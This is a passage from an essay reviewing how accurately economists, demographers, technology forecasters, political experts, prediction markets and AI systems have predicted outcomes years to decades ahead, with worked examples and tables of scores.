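They collected 136 series, each covering roughly 150 years, on ten variables in up to 18 countries. Starting with the first 48 years of each series, they forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and forecast again. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time.

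They compared six methods. The three simplest assume that a series will stay near its past average, gradually return to that average, or stay near its current level. The economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson developed the other three, which use only the slow swings in the data.

The best method depended on the kind of series. Growth in GDP, productivity, prices, money and population tends to revert to an average, as do stock returns. Interest rates, real exchange rates and investment as a percentage of GDP can drift for decades. The table gives the median percentage of outcomes that fell inside the 68% ranges.

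| Method | Returning series, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Wandering series, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the past | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Gradual return to the average | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| No change | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Gradual return works well for growth rates up to 25 years ahead, and "no change" works tolerably for interest rates and similar series. One of the Müller and Watson methods, which estimates from the data how long shocks last, did about as well as gradual return. No method was reliable at 50 years. The wrong method can be very misleading. For example, 25-year ranges for interest rates based on the past average missed the outcome about nine times in ten.

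Even the good results vary by series, and for a quarter of the wandering series, the "no change" ranges contained the 25-year outcome less than 39% of the time. Successive 25-year periods overlap almost entirely, so each series provides at most four separate tests at 25 years and two at 50. Lunsford and West (2026) reach the same conclusions about 10 and 25 years in a later version of the study, published in the *Journal of Econometrics*.

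A forecast range can be right as often as claimed without being informative, like a 50% forecast of heads for every coin flip. Suppose a forecaster says every year that there is a 68% chance income per head will grow by an average of 1% to 3% a year over the next 25 years, and is right 68% of the time. Because the range never changes, it doesn't help anyone distinguish a good quarter-century from a bad one, and it has zero skill against the long-run average. It is still useful for planning. Incomes would rise by 28% in 25 years at the bottom of the range and more than double at the top, so a pension fund can work out how large a reserve it needs.

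Lunsford and West measure both qualities with the Winkler score, which adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a 68% range, the penalty is 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. If the range for growth is 1% to 3%, it scores 2 when growth is 2% and 8.25 when growth is 4%.

For growth rates and the other returning series, forecasting a gradual return scored within about 1% of forecasting the average of the past at every horizon. The gradual-return ranges contained the outcome more often, but they were also wider. For the wandering series, forecasting "no change" scored 48% better than forecasting the average of the past at 10 years, 17% better at 25 and 9% better at 50. Today's interest rate is therefore quite useful for forecasting rates over the next decade and much less useful over the next half-century,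 while this year's growth is of little use for forecasting growth over either period.

### Populations

Population forecasts have an advantage over economic ones because many of the people they concern are already alive. Everyone who will be 65 or older in 2050 is now over 40. To forecast their number, demographers need to predict only death rates, which usually change slowly, and migration.

The number of children is harder to forecast. Imagine a country of 75 million people with a million births a year, where everyone lives to 75. Demographers expect births to continue at that rate, but women immediately start having 10% fewer children. After 25 years there are 10% fewer people under 25 than forecast, but the number over 25 is as forecast, so the total population is only 3.3% below the forecast. If women give birth at 30, births fall again after 30 years, when the smaller generation starts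 having children, and after 50 years the total is 9% below the forecast.

A school planner would notice that error within five years, but a pension planner could ignore it for decades. Migration has less momentum, since a war or a new law can change it within a year. Migration also matters more for a city than for a country, and not at all for the whole world.

A population's growth rate is much less predictable than its size. In Lunsford and West's data, population growth had a median persistence of 0.81 from one year to the next. If each year's growth depends only on the previous year's growth and random noise, today's rate explains 12% of the variance five years ahead and under 2% at ten. But yearly growth is small compared with the population, so errors in the growth rate take time to produce large errors in size. If planners expect 1% growth a year and the population grows by 0.5%, their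 forecast will be 5% too high after ten years and 13% too high after 25.

A 1980 forecast that Open Philanthropy reviewed predicted that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4% too high after 20 years. This accuracy doesn't necessarily show special skill. The forecast implied growth of about 1.8% a year, close to the rate in the mid-1970s, so simply extending that trend would have worked about as well.

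In a larger review with less favorable results, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 135 demographic forecasts made at least ten years ahead and counted 41% as successes. One source was a 1969 United Nations report on urban and rural populations up to 2000, in which 17 of 40 forecasts succeeded. The size of urban populations depends heavily on migration, and also on where statisticians draw a city's boundary. Mullins found several forecasts that did not say whether they meant a city alone or its whole metropolitan area.

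The scoring rule also makes demographers look worse at forecasting than they are. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if it missed its stated date by no more than 30% of its horizon, so a 20-year forecast could come true up to six years early or late. If a population grows by 2% a year, a forecast that is 4% too high comes true about two years late and passes. If the population grows by 0.2% a year, the same error makes the forecast about 20 years late, and it fails.

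### The cost of technologies

The cost of a watt of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far such trends can be trusted. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

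log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

Here μ is the long-run yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Forecasters don't know μ, so they estimate it as the average yearly change over the past m years and extend that trend from today's cost.

This forecast can go wrong in two ways. As in any random walk, new shocks build up a variance of τK² over τ years, where K is the typical size of one shock. The estimate of μ is also wrong, because it contains the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by τ, so it contributes τ²K²/m. Altogether, the expected squared error is

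K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, the expected squared error is (20 + 20)K² = 40K², where K is one year's typical shock. The typical error is the square root of that, about 6.3K. If forecasters also have to estimate K from the same data, the exact formula multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of years of data. This raises the squared error to 44.7K² and the typical error to 6.7K.

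New shocks matter more at horizons shorter than m, so at first the error grows roughly with the square root of time. At longer horizons, error in the estimated trend matters more, and the total error grows almost in proportion to time. A short record therefore makes long-range forecasts much less accurate. With only five years of data, the simple formula gives 100 units at 20 years instead of 40.

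Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and household appliances. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous six years of costs, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The squared errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but were roughly twice as large as the formula implies. This is probably because shocks tend to persist, so one unusually good year often follows another. Farmer and Lafond added this persistence to the model and chose its strength to match the observed errors. This raises the typical error in the 20-year example from 6.7 to about 9 times one year's shock.

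Although their errors grow, the forecasts can become more useful at longer horizons, compared with assuming no change. One example is a technology with 20 years of past data, whose cost falls by about 5% a year with a typical shock of 10%. One year ahead, the trend is small compared with the shock, so extending it removes only 16% of the squared error from assuming no change. Twenty years ahead, the trend has cut the cost by nearly two-thirds, and extending it removes 46% of that error, even with the adjustment for persistent shocks. Forecasts of global warming improve with the horizon for the same reason, and they also depend on the trend continuing.

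Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast solar panel prices in 2030. Their figures imply a median price of about 15 cents per watt, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 68% range from about 5 to 42 cents. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. A factory owner might find that range too wide to plan production, but a government in 2013 could have concluded from it that solar power would probably become much cheaper.

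The test somewhat favored the method because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They kept only those whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, which nobody could have known at the start. Even among these, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

Other researchers predict costs from the total amount produced so far, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests this approach on past data in much the same way, but it assumes forecasters already know how much will be produced, which in practice they would also have to predict.

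### When a technology will arrive

Predicting when something new will appear is harder than extending the cost trend of something that already exists. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reviewed about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, using the same 30% rule that Mullins later applied. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Of the nine characteristics they examined, only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

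Mullins, who had worked on that study, went on to check 435 forecasts from 16 documents and found no decline beyond ten years:

| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

The 30% rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a 30-year one. A constant success rate therefore suggests that the typical error in the date grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

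The choice of documents probably helps explain why Mullins's review found more long-range successes than Fye and colleagues did. A NASA report that extended numerical trends in space technology was right 68% of the time, while a 1964 report based mostly on expert opinion was right less than 20% of the time. With so few documents, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the subject or the authors. Mullins's review covered economics, energy and the environment as well as technology, but this wider coverage does not explain the difference, because its technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and its economic forecasts only 18%.

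Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, by assuming an event was equally likely in any year of a 59-year period. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the review, did not find this baseline convincing. A fairer baseline might be the forecasts of an ordinary educated person of the time, or of someone who extended existing trends, but nobody recorded such forecasts.

Two other reviews suggest that information technology is easier to forecast than most things. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reports how a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel rated fewer than half of all the predictions as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computers were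 already improving steadily in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much higher success rate. They took 81 predictions about warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

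These scores are not comparable with those in the other reviews. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had appeared. They also removed qualifications such as "if research succeeds" and left out statements too vague to judge. They had no baseline and did not count important technologies missing from the forecasts. The 81 statements include opposite predictions, for example that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and that they would not. A military planner could reasonably conclude that such lists point to promising areas of research, but not that three-quarters of the predicted weapons will arrive on time.

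Loose wording is a problem for all these reviews. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether it came true depends on how many days ahead a weather forecast has to be reliable, and how often. Another 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Mullins judged that 41% of the forecasts she checked needed at least moderate interpretation. Some seemed to predict things that already existed, such as a light, rocket-type infantry weapon by 1984, although soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942.

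Researchers can leave out the vaguest forecasts, but the rest may not be typical. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that had seemed clear enough to assess. Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, so a reviewer can't tell whether a failed forecast was made confidently or as a long shot. The success rates are a rough guide to how often published predictions come true, but weaker evidence of how much anyone could have predicted.

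The measures in this table differ, so its rows do not form a ranking.

| Variable | Horizon | Remaining skill |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly GDP growth | 1 to 3 quarters | Some at first, then none that the tests can detect |
| Inflation over a year | About 3 quarters | Mostly from price changes that have already happened |
| Average growth in GDP or productivity | 10 to 25 years | Honest ranges, but almost no improvement on the long-run average |
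| Interest rates, real exchange rates and investment share | 10 years | "No change" scores 48% better than the long-run average |
| The same variables | 25 years | "No change" scores 17% better |
| World population | 20 years | One forecast was 4% too high, about as good as extending the trend |
| Cost of a steadily improving technology | 20 years | Extending the trend removes perhaps half the squared error of "no change" |
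| Date when a new technology arrives | More than 10 years | 14% to 37% of forecasts come true near the stated date |

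## How fast human forecasters lose skill on political and general questions

Most old technology forecasts are hard to score because they came without probabilities. The record in politics is better because psychologists have asked forecasters for probabilities since the 1980s. Few of those forecasts concern events more than five years away. The main exception is the set Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, which includes the nuclear forecasts described earlier.

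### Bombs and borders

Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. The 34 who took part in 1997 included eleven nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. Both groups answered the nuclear questions, and the 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a province leaving Canada or Russia taking land from Ukraine. Nine of these changes happened within 25 years.

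The table compares the border forecasters' results with the nuclear specialists' results given earlier, again using the base rate as the baseline. Tetlock and colleagues found the same rounded scores for border specialists and non-specialists, so one column covers both.

| Horizon | Nuclear specialists | Baseline | Skill | Border forecasters | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
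| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Error rose with the horizon on both topics, but skill did not fall steadily on either. The border forecasters were about as skilful at ten years as at five, then lost most of their advantage over the base rate. Rounding could change their skill by about 0.06, too little to explain that drop. But only four of the nine border changes came after the tenth year, including Sudan's split in 2011 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, so the result might have been quite different with four other events.

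Tetlock and colleagues estimate that error grew by about 0.005 a year on the border questions and 0.002 a year on the nuclear ones. Error therefore grew about 2.5 times as fast on the border questions, though the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7 because both figures are rounded. Changing base rates do not explain the difference, since the baseline's error rose by 0.08 between five and 25 years on both topics. Over the same period, the border forecasters' error rose by 0.09 and the nuclear specialists' by only 0.03.

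Another measure of skill is the gap between the average probability forecasters gave to changes that happened and the average they gave to changes that did not. For the nuclear specialists, this gap was 55 percentage points at five years and 63 at 25 years. For non-specialists on the border questions, it was 33 points at five years, 39 at ten years and 27 at 25 years.

Specialists had no advantage on borders, where their average Brier score over all three horizons was 0.097, against 0.092 for everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists had firmer principles to work with, since building a bomb depends on engineering as well as politics. They think a few questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions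 or aid could change its mind. The answers for North Korea were much the same for decades, which may be why forecasts based on them stayed accurate for so long.

### How much the 25-year results can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10%, and the instructions told them to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Rounding hardly affects the Brier score. If an event has a 4% chance, the expected score is 0.040 for a forecast of zero and 0.038 for a forecast of 4%. But rounding hides whether forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, which matters a great deal when the event is a catastrophe.

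The team also picked questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be relatively calm. So the results show that some political questions are predictable 25 years ahead, but we can't tell from them how many are.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The last column shows what the specialists' ten-year estimate would imply if the annual risk were constant.

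| Horizon | Nuclear specialists | Others | Constant risk, from the specialists' ten-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 23% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 40% |

The specialists' averages are close to what a constant risk of about 0.5% a year would give. By the same calculation, the non-specialists' 13% for ten years would grow to 75% over a century, but they said 42%. The averages of a group whose members disagree need not fit a constant yearly risk, so this doesn't prove that the non-specialists reasoned badly. The two groups disagreed about the next ten years but agreed about the next hundred. The specialists have scored better so far because no such attack has happened, but that record gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2097.

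Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. On this projection, a little after year 50 the border forecasters would do no better than someone who always says 50%, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that at year 100. Always saying 50% is a low bar, because a forecaster who knows the base rate never does worse. The border forecasters could easily fall behind the base rate decades before they fell to the level of always saying 50%.

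### What the earlier tournaments showed

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored thousands of forecasts by specialists, mostly one to five years ahead. In *Superforecasting*, he and Gardner later wrote that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". People often cite the 2005 research as proof that political forecasting is useless beyond a few years.

Accuracy declined toward chance but did not reach it. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the review for Open Philanthropy, looked up the scores and found a smaller difference between short and long horizons than the claim had led him to assume. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, so the book could not show that forecasting fails beyond five years.

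"Chance" is also a weaker baseline than the base rate. Many of the book's questions offered three answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so a random guesser would be right a third of the time. Experts did better than that, but they struggled to beat outsiders from other fields, and they had trouble beating base rates on economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. A planner with a table of base rates might therefore have had little need for the experts, even for one-year forecasts.

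The Good Judgment Project, a later tournament that Tetlock helped to run, asked mostly about events one to six months away. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from its unpublished final report to IARPA, the American intelligence agency that sponsored the project. The chart shows roughly how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. Ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters, whom the project had singled out for their accuracy, did substantially better than chance at 375 days, and about as well then as at 125 days. Both groups were almost always right just before a question closed.

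Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with superforecasters losing accuracy "fairly slowly" over longer periods. That is possible, but eight months of flat accuracy is a short period from which to extrapolate to ten years. The questions open for more than a year were also unusual for the project and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

His review was mainly about forecasts ten or more years ahead, and he concluded that the old ones teach us little, partly because of vague wording, missing baselines and forecasters who often had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent old studies ever went back to check them. Few studies were designed to show which methods made forecasts better. It is unclear how far the results apply to other people's decisions. Tetlock chose precise questions that suited base rates, whereas Open Philanthropy's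 staff often write their own forecasts quickly and loosely while preparing a grant.

Tetlock's 25-year results, published four years after the review, avoid several of these problems because they have clear questions, probabilities and a baseline. But the participants were anonymous and rushed, so weak incentives remain a problem.

### Why distant questions do not look harder

Metaculus and PredictionBook offer far more data, though over shorter periods. In this data, niplav noticed that forecasts on a given question improve as its resolution date approaches, yet, puzzlingly, people do not clearly do worse on long-range questions than on short-range ones.

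Charles Dillon found the same pattern in a 2021 analysis for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, using 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts:

| Time from forecast to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

On Metaculus, the score of the combined community forecast rose only slightly, from 0.151 under one year to 0.169 beyond two years.

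Dillon checked whether experienced users made more of the long-range forecasts on PredictionBook and found no difference large enough to matter, so better forecasters do not seem to be the explanation.

The choice of questions probably explains part of it. Questions about the distant future tend to cover things that change slowly, such as population or climate, while short-term questions are often about elections and markets. niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than guessing, but the answer depended almost entirely on the curve used. With one curve, the horizon was 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. With another, it was 75 days for Metaculus and less than a day for PredictionBook.

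Lower base rates also make a low Brier score easier to get at long range. Dillon found that users gave lower probabilities to distant events and that even these were too high, so "yes" outcomes must have been rarer among them. Suppose 40% of the events under a year away happened, but only 20% of those over five years away. The baseline's score would fall from 0.24 to 0.16, and the published scores would imply that skill fell from 0.33 to 0.13, even though the raw error also fell.

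Another possible cause is that some questions resolve early. Both analyses measured the time from a forecast to the question's actual resolution, not to its deadline. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether an event will happen within five years, and each event has a 10% chance of happening in any year. The correct forecast at the start is 41%. After four years, 344 questions will have resolved "yes". Another 66 will resolve "yes" in the fifth year, and the remaining 590 will resolve "no" at the deadline.

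If we sort the opening forecasts by how long they took to resolve, a forecast of 41% looks far too high for those that took more than four years, where only 10% of the events happened, and far too low for those that took less, where every event happened. The Brier score is 0.19 for the slow group and 0.35 for the fast one. The forecasters were perfectly calibrated, but this sorting makes them appear to overestimate the chance of distant events and to predict them more accurately than near ones.

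Dillon found that forecasters overestimated the chance of "yes", and that the bias seemed to grow with the horizon. Under the correction he fitted to PredictionBook data, a 70% forecast corresponded to a probability of about 64% if the question resolved within a year and about 49% if it took more than five years. He suggests that people neglect base rates and find it hard to give a plausible event a very low probability when it has years to happen. He also considered whether they fall back on 50% when they know little, but 50% forecasts were, if anything, less common at long range.

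Early resolution could produce some of the same bias even if nobody made a mistake. The size of this effect depends on how many questions ask whether something will happen *by* a date rather than *on* it. A young website also has a bias in the other direction, because most of its long questions that will end in "no" are still open, and analysts see mostly the ones that have already come true. Sorting forecasts by deadline, and waiting until every deadline has passed, would avoid both problems. Until someone does this, Dillon's correction is a reason to check the base rate before trusting a distant "yes", but not a formula to apply. Dillon did not recommend applying it either, because it left long-range forecasts poorly calibrated when he tried it on new data.

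### Prices on prediction markets

Prediction markets provide newer and much larger samples. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders and journalists read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Polymarket, one of the largest, reported in 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before resolution. It counted a price as correct if it was above 50 cents for an event that happened or below 50 cents for one that didn't.

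*Whether Is Not When* (2026) reports that 74% of the yes-or-no markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 ended in "no", so always predicting "no" would have been right 74% of the time. If the same share applied to the markets behind the 90.4% figure, predictions based on market prices were wrong about 63% less often than that.

Counting each contract separately can also exaggerate foresight. A week before an American military strike, 25 Polymarket contracts were open on whether it would happen by various deadlines. Seven of the deadlines passed before the strike, and all seven contracts were priced below 50 cents. Each counts as a correct forecast, although the traders may have had no idea when the strike would come. The paper therefore reads all the deadlines together to separate whether an event will happen from when.

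Market prices generally get more accurate as the resolution date approaches, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found when it compared them with forecasts by AI models. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked instead at calibration, using 353 million trades on Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi. He fitted the equation

logit(true frequency) = a + b × logit(price)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x). If a is zero and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%.

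On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before, so prices that far out were too cautious. Political prices were too cautious at almost every horizon, with b at 1.83 between two days and a month before the close. With b at that value and a at zero, a political contract priced at 70 cents had about an 83% chance of paying out. Polymarket's political prices also tended to be too cautious.

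Moving such a price further towards 50%, out of distrust for distant forecasts, would make it worse. But in many cases these horizons are a few months at most, so the result is little evidence about forecasts made decades ahead. Le also estimates that roughly half of the variation he found between topics, horizons and trade sizes was statistical noise.

Kalshi's political markets were the best at separating events that happened from events that did not, even though they were the worst calibrated. Le's published scores imply that political prices had a skill of about 0.51 against the base rate, compared with 0.25 to 0.35 for sport, weather, finance and the other topics. The scores give more weight to heavily traded contracts, so a few large elections may account for much of the difference.

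Some of the apparent doubt in a prediction market price may reflect traders' reluctance to tie up their money. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that a trader's money stays locked up until the market settles. Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months the "no" side cost about 96 cents. That price implied a 4% chance that he would return, but even a trader certain that he wouldn't had little reason to pay more, because buying "no" would have earned only about 4.2% over most of a year.

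In their model, a price is the probability multiplied by a discount factor that shrinks as the time to settlement grows. They estimated this factor from contracts that stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and never reversed. This discount accounted for 48% to 88% of the tendency of near-certain contracts to trade lower when settlement was further away. Anyone who treats such prices as probabilities and then discounts distant outcomes again for uncertainty is discounting for the delay twice.

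Traders' money is tied up until a contract settles, but that cannot explain in general why political prices are too close to 50 cents. For the delay to turn an 83% chance into a price of 70 cents, traders would have to discount the contract's expected value by 16% for a wait of about a week.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The newest test with specified time horizons began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines ranging from two or three years away to 2100. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

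By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts on them. AI had advanced much faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems later achieved, as reported in the institute's shorter account, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

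| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants instead overestimated progress on climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

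The four AI misses are not independent, because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would probably get all four wrong. The misses still show that three years can be a long horizon in a fast-changing field. Some forecasts about nuclear weapons, by contrast, held up over 25 years.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but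 it did not beat the rule that the current trend will continue.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about the risks up to 2100, especially those from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The accuracy scores have not resolved the disagreement, because the most accurate participants held much the same range of views about 2100 as the least accurate.

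That could mean that skill at forecasting three years ahead does not carry over to forecasting 78 years ahead. But 38 questions, several of them closely related, may also be too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute can compare the same people's accuracy at about three years and at eight. One of those questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

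## Whether better forecasters, including AI systems, can see and plan further ahead

Past forecasts show how far ahead people have been able to predict, but a much more capable forecaster might predict further. Barak and Edelman doubt this because they expect sophisticated forecasts to be no more accurate than simple rules at long range. AI systems offer a partial test. In about two years, they have gone from clearly losing to the best human forecasters to roughly matching them, so we can check whether they can also predict further ahead than before.

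### Error that skill can remove

Suppose someone who knew everything there is to know today would give an event a probability of q. A forecaster who says f instead can expect a Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

No forecaster can reduce the first part, which comes from the world's unpredictability. The second part comes from the forecaster's ignorance and can shrink to zero. If q is 30% and the forecaster says 60%, unpredictability contributes 0.21 and ignorance 0.09.

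Over many questions, the value of skill depends on how much q varies between them. Suppose half of a set of one-year questions have a q of 10% and the other half 50%. Always stating the base rate of 30% scores 0.21. A perfect forecaster, who knows each question's q, scores 0.17, a skill of 19%. Ten years ahead, the same two groups might have a q of 25% and 35%. The perfect forecaster's skill is then only about 1%, and a table of base rates scores almost as well. Barak and Edelman have this situation in mind.

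Nobody can observe q, so a good track record shows only the minimum skill that is possible, not the maximum. The nuclear specialists' skill of 0.50 at 25 years suggests that, luck aside, at least half of the baseline's error on those questions was avoidable, and a better forecaster might have avoided more.

How much further ahead a better forecaster can see depends on why forecasts fail. In a chaotic system such as the weather, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only a few days. Series that return to an average behave similarly. If the predictable share halves every 3.3 years, a forecaster who starts with twice another's skill can look 3.3 years further ahead before falling to the same level.

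When forecasting trends, however, greater intelligence can help more at longer horizons. Part of the error in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts comes from not knowing the true trend. By their formula, with 20 years of past data, this part makes up 5% of the squared error at one year, half at 20 years and 80% at 80 years. A forecaster who could work out the true trend, perhaps from the physics of solar cells or the history of similar products, would therefore gain most at the longest horizons, assuming the trend never changes.

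### AI forecasters in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar websites. A program generates the rest from databases of, for example, share prices and armed conflicts.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The typical member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range of December 2025 to January 2028.

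The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed in July 2026. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Its overall score was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', as were those of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often concern unusual events where databases are little help. The institute did not break these results down by horizon.

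Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. The institute had already warned that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Another difficulty is that the forecasters, both human and AI, could see a recent market price before they answered the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, compared 527 entries with the market price. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters because it used a price ten days newer than the one they had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a demonstrable improvement on the market.

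Dominus also measured how much the market price helps the institute's own baseline models. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A forecaster that simply repeated the price would have scored 70.9. A high rank on market questions may therefore depend a good deal on what human traders already knew.

Models that rely only on their training data forecast poorly. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested such models on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold and compared each model with the market on the date the model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were about twice the market's on average. But giving a model more tools does not guarantee better forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which several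 systems forecast as well or better after researchers removed the language model from them.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by recruiting ten professional forecasters for each tournament. It compares their combined answers with the combined answers of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

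| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

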